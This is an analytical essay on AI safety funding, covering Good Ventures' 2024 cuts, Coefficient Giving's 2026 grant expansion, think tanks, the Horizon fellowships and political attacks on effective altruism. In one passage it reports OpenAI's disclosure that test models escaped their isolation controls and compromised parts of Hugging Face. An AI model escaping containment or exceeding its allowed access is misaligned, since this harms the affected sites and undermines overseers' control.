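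A funder can steer research toward its own preferences even if everyone speaks freely. Students choose subjects that lead to jobs, and directors hire for the projects they can pay for. After a few years, fewer people are left to propose anything else, which makes it look as though the funder was right to ignore the alternatives.

Coefficient Giving deliberately shapes the field, and considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist. This can work very well. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project of students connected with Stanford. The project became MATS, which now trains about 100 people at a time for careers in AI safety. But an idea gets this kind of help only if the funder's staff think of it or like it.

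Finally, a large funder's mistakes spread when others copy its decisions. If each of three funders has a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing a promising line of research, and they judge independently, the chance that all three dismiss it is 0.2³, or less than 1%. That chance rises to 20% if two of them copy the third. In *An update from Good Ventures*, a 2024 discussion on the effective altruists' forum, one participant had heard from people who used Open Philanthropy's budget split as a guide for dividing their own money or time.

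### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would withdraw from "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, not enter new causes in the near term. The cuts were less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures had already told the affected grantees. It apologised to them and said that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

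Good Ventures said it had made this decision without Open Philanthropy's staff. According to its website, Good Ventures had no full-time employees and relied on Open Philanthropy and GiveWell for research and recommendations. So the decision came from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the grantmakers who normally advised them had to tell grantees about the consequences.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the causes it had stopped funding. Participants in the forum discussion named the welfare of wild animals, farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, and research on whether AI systems, or "digital minds", could have interests that matter morally. Parts of the rationalist community, including Lightcone, also lost support.

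A 5% cut can remove most of a small area's funding. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a writer replying for the research group Rethink Priorities says that grants for work on invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, promised to keep the insect research going through 2026, but other projects had no secure replacement funding. The writer guessed that the group had also lost significant funding for work on digital minds.

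Moskovitz explained his reasons in the forum discussion. Every cause took some of his attention, and he had to answer people who disliked the grants. He was willing to do this for work he strongly believed in, such as his national political giving, even though that giving made him anxious about retribution. He was less willing to do it for insects, because after long thought he was still not convinced that they should come before chickens, cows and pigs.

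Other participants suggested that Moskovitz could give a large endowment to an independent grantmaker and let it take the blame. He had once proposed this himself, but his team told him critics would not accept it. He described the reaction to a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city still held him responsible.

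This explains why a donor with plenty of money might still avoid controversial grants, but it doesn't fully explain why he could not leave more of the decisions to his advisers. Moskovitz wrote that he had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust the community by default, and that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if supporting it did more good than harm on average.

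Lightcone's Oliver Habryka objected that this was closer to a blacklist than a choice of fewer causes. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported, but Open Philanthropy could no longer fund Lightcone. Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know every grantee, that he had first tried narrower cuts, and that only broad ones had reduced the problem enough.

Habryka also argued that unusual research had attracted donors such as Vitalik Buterin, McCaleb and Jaan Tallinn, so cutting it would make the field even more dependent on Good Ventures. Moskovitz doubted that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's earlier support. He had seen the movement become less attractive to other funders as its causes multiplied. Neither man had much evidence about what other donors would have done.

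The discussion contains some evidence of self-censorship. Habryka said people had become afraid to work on subjects Moskovitz might dislike. Moskovitz accepted that Habryka knew these people better than he did, and that his own decisions had had a chilling effect. He said he hadn't intended this effect and would try to reduce it.

Habryka gave a fuller account in a podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy's staff could not easily ask Moskovitz for exceptions, so a project had to be good and also look obviously harmless. If this is right, the staff will have turned down some projects that Moskovitz would have been happy to fund. The podcast's host warned listeners that the episode was one-sided.

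People argued openly with the field's largest donor, and he spent hours answering them. That doesn't show that critics had little to fear, because Habryka, the harshest of them, had already lost most of his support from Open Philanthropy. People who still had grants had more to lose, and a public discussion can't show how many of them chose to say nothing.

Good Ventures partly reversed the withdrawal less than two years later. In October 2025 it was again willing to support work on digital minds, and would consider some research on humanity's long-term prospects and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. The reversal came too late for a group that had already dismissed its researchers.

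### How Lightcone and MIRI raised money afterwards

Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw its funding from Lightcone before the 2024 announcement. According to *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), Open Philanthropy recommended $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Habryka said the refusal to fund the rest came without warning after six months of delays, when he still expected to discuss his plans. The exit grant at least gave Lightcone some time to adjust.

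Lightcone later told donors that it had lost this support for reasons mostly unrelated to how well it used money. It pointed to a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked people whose work it valued what had helped them. LessWrong had cost about $46 for each point of impact in the survey, compared with $88 for the career advisers 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Because the survey covered only these people, it could not show whom LessWrong had put off or whether the site had done harm. But it suggests that Open Philanthropy did not withdraw its support because it thought LessWrong was useless.

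Lightcone replaced its large funders with many smaller donors and income from its Lighthaven venue. In 2025 Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million and cost $3.6 million, including $1 million in interest on its mortgage. Lightcone's other work cost about $1.7 million, and it also had to pay $1 million in interest left over from 2024. It therefore needed about $3.1 million in donations that year and raised almost exactly that.

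Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised. SFF had promised to add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million. Lightcone survived, but its head had to spend a good deal of time asking for money, and Tallinn remained important to it.

MIRI had more savings when it turned to policy and public argument in 2023. A $15.6 million cryptocurrency gift it received in 2021 had a yearly spending limit, so at least $5.6 million of it remained in 2025, unless MIRI lost it on investments. These savings let MIRI change its whole programme without first persuading a grantmaker.

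In September 2025 MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It became a New York Times bestseller, and Lightcone helped with its website and marketing. That December MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million.

A book for the general public can bring in donors who have never heard of Open Philanthropy, so MIRI's new work may suit small donors better than its mathematics did. Raising money from the public may also tempt a charity to say whatever brings in the most donations. But MIRI had been warning of extinction for many years before it needed this money, so there is little reason to think it chose that message to attract donations.

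### A new name and other donors

After the 2024 withdrawal, Open Philanthropy called its heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk and invited people who wanted to give more than $1 million a year to ask for its advice. It was also looking for new donors because, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending at which its founders would give away their fortune within their lifetimes. The staff had always planned to help other donors once Good Ventures reached that point, and reported "a surprising degree of early success".

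In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. By the following spring it was advising dozens of other funders on AI safety, though it still expected about $1 billion from Good Ventures in 2026. Having more donors would reduce the harm if Moskovitz withdrew again. But if they all follow the same staff's recommendations, they will repeat the staff's mistakes, and projects the staff reject will still struggle to find money.

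Longview has its own advisers and researchers, so it adds a second set of opinions as well as more donors. It also runs a fund for digital minds, one of the areas Good Ventures had stopped funding. Longview doesn't publish the reports on its private funds, so outsiders can't easily tell how often its choices differ from Coefficient Giving's.

Manifund is far smaller but publishes all its grants. Its 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, while the 226 in Coefficient Giving's public lists averaged about $1.8 million. Manifund's regrantors give newcomers more people to ask for funding, but few of its grants are large enough to sustain an established research group.

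Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026, planned to give about $20 million in its first round. It uses SFF's S-process but aims to run four rounds a year with less work for applicants. Its first funders include Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund and Moskovitz, although Habryka, who started the programme, is one of Moskovitz's strongest critics. The programme adds new people who can approve projects, but much of its money comes from donors the field already had.

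### The expansion of 2026

While the field was looking for other donors, its largest donor increased its giving much faster than the others could. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion, about six times the 2024 amount. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

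Much of this went into very large grants. The $160 million for Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads, was the largest AI safety grant the foundation had made, and nearly equalled the 2024 total. Most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, a category that also includes biosecurity, date from 2026.

Established groups also received much larger grants. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, received more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, received $68 million over three years. That is about $23 million a year, up from less than $8.5 million a year from the same funder over the previous four years. Epoch planned to roughly triple its capacity.

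Coefficient Giving grew so quickly both because transformative AI might arrive soon and because it expected a wave of new philanthropic money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so an early grant could help them use later donations well. Coefficient Giving's staff also encouraged strong grantees to ask for more, including money for computing power and higher salaries.

An organisation that triples in size on one funder's money needs three times as much to carry on if that funder leaves, and small donors who could once have kept it going may no longer be able to. Long grants delay the problem. Epoch knows its income for three years, but it will have many more salaries to pay when the grant ends.

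### Speed and scrutiny

Coefficient Giving also shortened its investigations and gave more authority to the staff closest to each grant, so a typical grant now needs only one approval besides the investigator's. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation.

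Open Philanthropy had been far more thorough before giving MIRI its first $500,000 in 2016. It would make no sense to do that much work for every grant. Applicants lose time while they wait, and some take other jobs. If powerful AI may arrive within a few years, a six-month delay also uses up a large part of the time left.

Whether a funder should hurry depends on how much harm a bad grant can do. Imagine that its staff can investigate 40 grants quickly or 20 thoroughly, and have enough money for either. A quarter of the quick grants turn out badly, but only a tenth of the thorough ones:

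| | Quick | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 40 | 20 |
| Good grants | 30 | 18 |
| Bad grants | 10 | 2 |
| Result if bad grants only waste money | 30 | 18 |
| Result if each bad grant undoes two good ones | 10 | 14 |

The quick method is better if bad grants merely waste money. The two methods are equally good when each bad grant undoes one and a half good ones, and the thorough method is better when bad grants do more harm than that. Most poor research grants achieve nothing and do little damage. But a grant that helps a company build dangerous AI sooner could do far more harm than a typical grant does good. This is the main complaint about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.

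Fast grantmaking is easier to defend for renewing a research group with a good record than for starting a very large organisation or funding work that could make AI more capable. Coefficient Giving says it has cut steps especially for grants clearly above its bar. This depends on the investigator and the approver recognising which grants are clear, and they may share a blind spot. Other funders cannot correct many of their mistakes, because more than half the field's money comes from one source.

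A funder can move quickly and still keep some control by paying in stages. It might approve the first year of a large grant within days, then ask two people with no ties to the project to review it before releasing the rest. Coefficient Giving called Tsimerman's $10 million an "initial" grant, which suggests that it left room to review the grant before giving more.

### Whether the field lacks grantmakers

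According to Coefficient Giving, staff time now limits its impact more than anything else. In spring 2026 it told applicants for grantmaking jobs that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. It said that when it failed to fill a post, those grants would usually be delayed by another year. It had to extend the deadline because too few people applied.

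A former employee of the foundation roughly estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. He regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to study them.

A writer who has been a temporary adviser to SFF found this hard to believe. He could name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He argued that SFF's advisers allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of looking at applicants, and that Coefficient Giving could do the same unless their judgement is too poor, in which case SFF should stop.

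Coefficient Giving replied that an organisation can lack money for several reasons even when its main funder likes it. It may want other donors to avoid depending on one. Its plans may be useful, but less useful than other grants. Or it may have found a use for more money so recently that its funder hasn't had time to reconsider. The new staff would also spend much of their time deciding what was missing from the field and finding people to start it, which takes far longer than answering applications.

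This reply makes it plausible that Coefficient Giving lacks staff while its grantees lack money, but it doesn't show that hiring full-time grantmakers is the only remedy. Coefficient Giving could give larger renewals to groups it already trusts, or let people outside its staff make grants from budgets it gives them. The Future Fund tried giving out budgets in this way in 2022, but many of its regrantors were slow to make any grants. People with both good judgement and enough spare time may be harder to find than expected.

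The shortage also affects who gets considered for funding. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that its staff could spend more time seeking out founders. This may produce better projects, but people with good ideas whom the staff don't already know now have one less way to reach them.

Hiring more grantmakers would help with this only if some of them know different people. Coefficient Giving said it had successfully hired several grantmakers straight from university or graduate school. A reader pointed out that all of them had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

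## Grants for AI policy and the political reaction, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 Georgetown University opened a think tank in Washington, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. This was the grantmaker's largest early AI-related grant, nearly twice what it had given OpenAI two years earlier. CSET received another $42 million in 2021. Its analysts studied subjects that already worried officials, such as China's AI industry and the supply of advanced chips, and some testified to Congress about existential risk.

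American tax law limits how donors like these can influence government. A private foundation may fund policy research, but it owes a heavy tax on money it earmarks for lobbying, or trying to sway particular bills. Charities may not support candidates at all. Donors can give their own money to campaigns, without a tax deduction, and Dustin Moskovitz has done so for years. Adding his foundation's research grants to his campaign gifts therefore combines money that the law treats very differently.

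### Think tanks

The news site Politico described this policy network in its October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and then became the head of RAND, a much older think tank. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion.

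RAND could easily have survived without these grants, because it takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from the American government. CSET might have had to close if Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it. But a fairly small grant can still change what a large institution studies, because the chief executive can use discretionary money to start a programme that no government client has asked for.

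In April 2023, the month of the AI grant, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed several people in a network of policy groups a proposal to license developers of advanced AI. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had already seen it. He said it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he asked for this because the draft was unfinished, and that its guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis. That may well be true, but a funder can still have influence by choosing which analysts to pay.

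Later that year, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's work had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This is some of the most direct evidence that a think tank in this network affected policy, although think tank leaders have good reason to tell their staff that the work matters.

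Newer groups were harder to trace to a single donor. Matsakis (2023) described three of them in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, an article for the news site Semafor. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its money through Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for AI governance. The entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance, and had already met with two dozen lawmakers.

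Only one of the three had funding that readers could trace to Moskovitz, though the founders of the other two had both helped run effective altruist student groups. The three were connected mostly by shared beliefs. The anonymous donors make influence harder to judge than Open Philanthropy does, because Open Philanthropy at least published its grants.

### Horizon and its fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays for AI and biosecurity specialists to work in government. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of specialists in 2022, and Horizon's founders ran the programme as Open Philanthropy consultants until they had their own legal entity. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs donor-advised funds, so the public can't see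 who gave that money.

Horizon chooses fellows through written applications and interviews, then trains them in how Washington works. Congressional offices, agencies and think tanks interview the fellows and decide whether to take them. Placements usually last a year and can often be extended. Horizon pays the salary, so the host gets a specialist at no cost. Some hosts later hire their fellow, as the Senate Commerce Committee did.

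By the time of Politico's report, fellows worked for all three senators who were leading on AI with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal was working on a plan to license AI companies, and his spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with it.

Politico and the Washington Examiner cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that allows this. The Act mainly covers people on loan to federal agencies, who must obey federal conflict-of-interest law while there. Congress has its own rules. An outside fellow who works full time for a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that benefit their sponsor, other than through what the fellow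 learns.

These rules work best when the sponsor sells something. If a drug company paid for a fellow, an office could keep that person away from drug prices. Open Philanthropy had no product, but it wanted government to take catastrophic risk seriously, and a fellow who drafts an AI safety bill may advance that goal. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest and spoke of the AI industry placing its staff in Congress. His reference to the industry was loose, since the money came from a foundation, but Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. He said any returns would go back into his philanthropy.

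David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide the link to Open Philanthropy.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not select for belief in long-term AI risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing them. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had written that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even without screening, a fellowship funded by people who worry about AI will tend to attract applicants who share that worry.

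The placements do not look partisan. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

The newspaper also looked for effects on policy. Horizon's profiles of two fellows mention work on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. But Banks had been hawkish on China for years, so he might have introduced the same bill without a fellow.

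Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He said he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. Until then, an office without a fellow may take its technical advice from the companies it is trying to regulate.

### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains early-career journalists and helps pay them while they report on AI for outlets such as TIME and NBC News. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell also publishes the newsletter Transformer, which discloses this funding.

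A New York Post article reposted in Awesome Capital's *cult like effective altruism spreads* (2026) claims that the effective altruism movement has "embedded" over 80 journalists in elite newsrooms. The repost does not explain how the newspaper counted them. Even if the number is right, a journalist who accepted a fellowship is not necessarily a member of the movement, and the editors who publish the journalist's stories do not work for it.

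Tarbell says its funders have no say over coverage, and Transformer has criticised AI safety researchers for being insular. The money can still affect how much gets written about AI, because an editor who gets an AI reporter for free will publish more on the subject than one who has to choose between that reporter and a courts reporter. Disclosure on Tarbell's website also does little for people who read a fellow's article in another outlet, unless that outlet adds a note.

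### Whether future dangers crowd out present ones

Many researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems objected to all this. Deborah Raji of Berkeley told Politico that a focus on existential danger would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. She wanted lawmakers to deal with bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress can give technology only brief attention, so advocates may get just one chance.

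The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. They traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traced those to twentieth-century eugenics. They argued that the same ideas and donors had driven both the race to build such systems and the campaign to make them safe, while people harmed by today's AI got little help. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined purpose to test it against, and recommended building systems for specific tasks.

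Many people who fear extinction would accept their engineering argument. The history is a weaker reason to ignore the risk, because a warning can be correct whatever its authors' intellectual predecessors believed. But the history is relevant to whether a few donors with a shared outlook should decide which warnings get attention.

In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim about attention with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured the public's concerns, while Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, where time for hearings is limited. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both kinds of harm, with reporting duties for the developers of the largest models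 and measures on discrimination and privacy.

Raji also said that civil society groups lacked the money and coordination of Open Philanthropy's network. By October 2023 Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on harms from future AI, according to Matsakis. The critics' side also had rich supporters, although they started after Open Philanthropy. Later in 2023 ten other foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised over $200 million for AI work in the public interest, and in 2025 a similar group promised $500 million over five years.

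The word "speculative" is also harder to defend than it was in 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. The break-in was far less serious than human extinction, but it was the kind of failure of control that these donors had been paying people to study.

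### Objections from AI companies and investors

Investors and some AI companies say that donors are paying for rules that would protect the largest companies and hurt everyone else. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to supporters of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers supported the ban because they would profit from selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen likened sincere believers in AI risk to the Baptists, and large AI companies that want less competition to the bootleggers.

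Raji, from the opposite political side, made much the same point about licensing. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine answered that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden the companies that build them and so help start-ups, whose systems are less dangerous.

Whether Levine is right depends on the level of spending at which the rule starts to apply. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year to maintain. That adds 0.5% to the training costs of a company that spends $1 billion a year on training, and 25% to those of a start-up that spends $20 million. If the law exempts anyone who spends under $100 million, the start-up pays nothing and Levine is right. But a challenger that grows to just over $100 million pays about 5%, ten times the leader's rate, so the rule can still protect the leader from its closest rivals.

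California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, had a threshold of this kind, covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The opposition from OpenAI and Meta suggests that the bill was not designed to help large AI companies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had also spoken against licensing in 2023, because he thought it looked like picking winners.

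Developers of open models have a stronger complaint. Anyone can download and change these models, and the original developer can't recall them or control what people do with them, so a law that holds developers responsible for later misuse is much harder on them than on a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Even a rule written purely for safety could favour closed models, though this lack of control may be a good reason to worry about the most powerful open ones.

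In 2025, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits and asked some of them about their funders. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind groups that opposed its restructuring plan. One of the nonprofits, Encode, had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that Musk did not fund the group and that OpenAI had also demanded Calvin's private messages about a California AI safety law.

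The question about Musk was reasonable, since he had been a large donor to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. Messages to legislators about a state law had much less to do with the lawsuit. Relative to their budgets, answering a subpoena costs a small charity far more than sending one costs OpenAI. Other groups might therefore keep quiet to avoid receiving one.

### The attack from the American right

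In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Several AI executives had just called for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI might kill everyone. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, argued that organisations tied to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would hold America back (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). Trump suggested that people who warn about AI were working for others who did not care about America's interests (Mother Jones, *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained*, 2026).

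*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo that circulated in the White House that month, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". Moskovitz's foundation had stopped funding work on shrimp two years earlier.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026).

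The most detailed financial claims came from the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group. It published a report in late April 2026, as the Bull Moose Project's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026) records. The executive summary of the Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of donors and people connected with Anthropic that moves money to left-of-centre causes. The total seems to be made up as follows:

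| Part of the total | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Promised but not yet given | $37.8 billion | 86% |
| Coefficient Giving's grants for all causes | $3.9 billion | 9% |
| Other money already given | $2.0 billion | 5% |
| Total | $43.7 billion | 100% |

Most of the "machine" therefore does not exist yet. The $37.8 billion exactly matches what Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the founders' pledges would be worth if Anthropic went public at its valuation at the time. Nobody knows what the shares will sell for or which causes will get the money.

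Much of what donors have already given had nothing to do with AI or party politics, since Coefficient Giving also funds work on malaria, scientific research and farm animals. But in the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti describes the whole $6 billion as support for Democrats and left-wing causes.

The report's best-known figure is that 99.8% of the political money went to Democrats. The summary applies this to the combined political giving of the whole network, more than $611 million. The press release applies it to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. A New York Post article quoted on Bubbles, a site that collects links, says that 99.8% of the candidates who received money were Democrats. These are three different claims, and unless the percentages happen to coincide, at most one of them can be what the Bull Moose Project calculated.

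The figures also depend on who counts as part of the network. The summary includes Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, both of whom gave heavily to Democrats for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Hastings's seat on Anthropic's board is some reason to include him, but Hoffman has argued against slowing AI down. Moskovitz accounts for $135 million, or 22% of the $611 million. The summary also counts Sam Bankman-Fried, who said after FTX collapsed that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but had given to Republicans in ways that hid his name. If so, totals drawn from public records understate the Republican share.

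The political leaning is real. By the Bull Moose Project's count, all of Moskovitz's $135 million went to Democrats. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left. This gives Republicans reason to ask whether such people will listen to them. But it doesn't show that the AI policy grants serve a party, and Horizon's placements suggest the grants don't.

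Other critics have mapped the connections. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* describes how right-wing writers on X, after the Anthropic researcher's resignation, began tracing money to groups such as METR and suspected an organised campaign. Such a map can show that two groups share a funder, but the same links would appear if the funder had simply supported people who already agreed. An essay in Pirate Wires (2026) puts 2025 giving by six effective altruist grantmakers at $1.25 billion. That is more than twice the roughly $554 million that all the main AI safety funders gave that year, so more than half of it must have gone to other causes.

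Leaders of the movement have replied along these lines. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health had received much more money than AI for many years. That may soon change, because Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Peter Singer wrote in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that donors had given over $2.6 billion to charities GiveWell recommends, which GiveWell estimates is enough to save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to critics who call the whole movement a political machine, but not to those who object only to the AI grants.

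In an editorial reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist found the attacks too crude but shared some of the worries. It argued that effective altruists had helped start OpenAI and Anthropic to control a dangerous technology, but had probably sped up its development by adding competitors.

Forlini reports that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown after the administration's campaign began, and that 63% of Americans in one poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If donors had created the public's fear of AI, one might expect it to have faded as people learned about the donors. Polls can't show where a belief came from, but news of AI systems breaking into companies probably alarmed people more in 2026 than any think tank did.

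### Election money and lobbying

Moskovitz committed $20 million to groups backing Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to a profile quoted in the forum post *new story about dustin moskovitz*. In 2022 a political committee set up by Bankman-Fried spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for Congress in Oregon who came from the effective altruist movement and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. One local resident nicknamed him "Mr. Creepy Funds", according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). The money became one of the main things voters knew about Flynn, and he lost the Democratic primary by a wide margin.

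By the 2026 elections AI companies and their investors were spending far more. These are the sums that the main committees had announced by February 2026:

| Committee | Main backers | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other investors | $125 million raised in 2025 |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $65 million planned |
| Public First Action | Anthropic and others | $20 million from Anthropic; target of $50 million to $75 million |

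Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state laws, and its ally Build American AI campaigns against what it calls "doomerism". Public First Action supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Both sides back Republicans and Democrats. Leading the Future and Meta together had $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift and over two and a half times the most that Public First Action hoped to raise. These were early figures, and committees often raise much of their money in the months before an election.

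The largest known gift in support of regulation came from an AI company, Anthropic, so the dispute was not simply between philanthropists and industry. Anthropic could gain if new rules burdened its rivals more than itself, while its opponents could gain if there were no new rules.

Supporters of the policy grants often reply that industry spends far more on lobbying. The biggest technology companies do. Meta spent over $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, though that included other issues, from privacy to taxes. The specialised AI companies did not when Politico published its investigation. OpenAI reported about $260,000 of federal lobbying in 2023, while Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were each spending about $3 million on lobbying.

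Lobbying reports omit much of what companies spend to influence government, including advertising and most public relations. Good Ventures' grant also paid for fellows who worked for elected officials, who could ignore them, whereas a lobbyist takes instructions from the company. Industry was clearly ahead on campaign spending in early 2026, but the philanthropists had been ahead for years in paying for experts inside government and think tanks.

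### Official inquiries in 2026

Several official inquiries in 2026 touched on AI or on nonprofit money. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to OpenAI about its response to the Hugging Face break-in and demanded records of how it handles AI systems that go rogue. He asked about the company's conduct, not about donors.

In October the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and planned to subpoena other organisations later, which could include nonprofits that test the companies' models.

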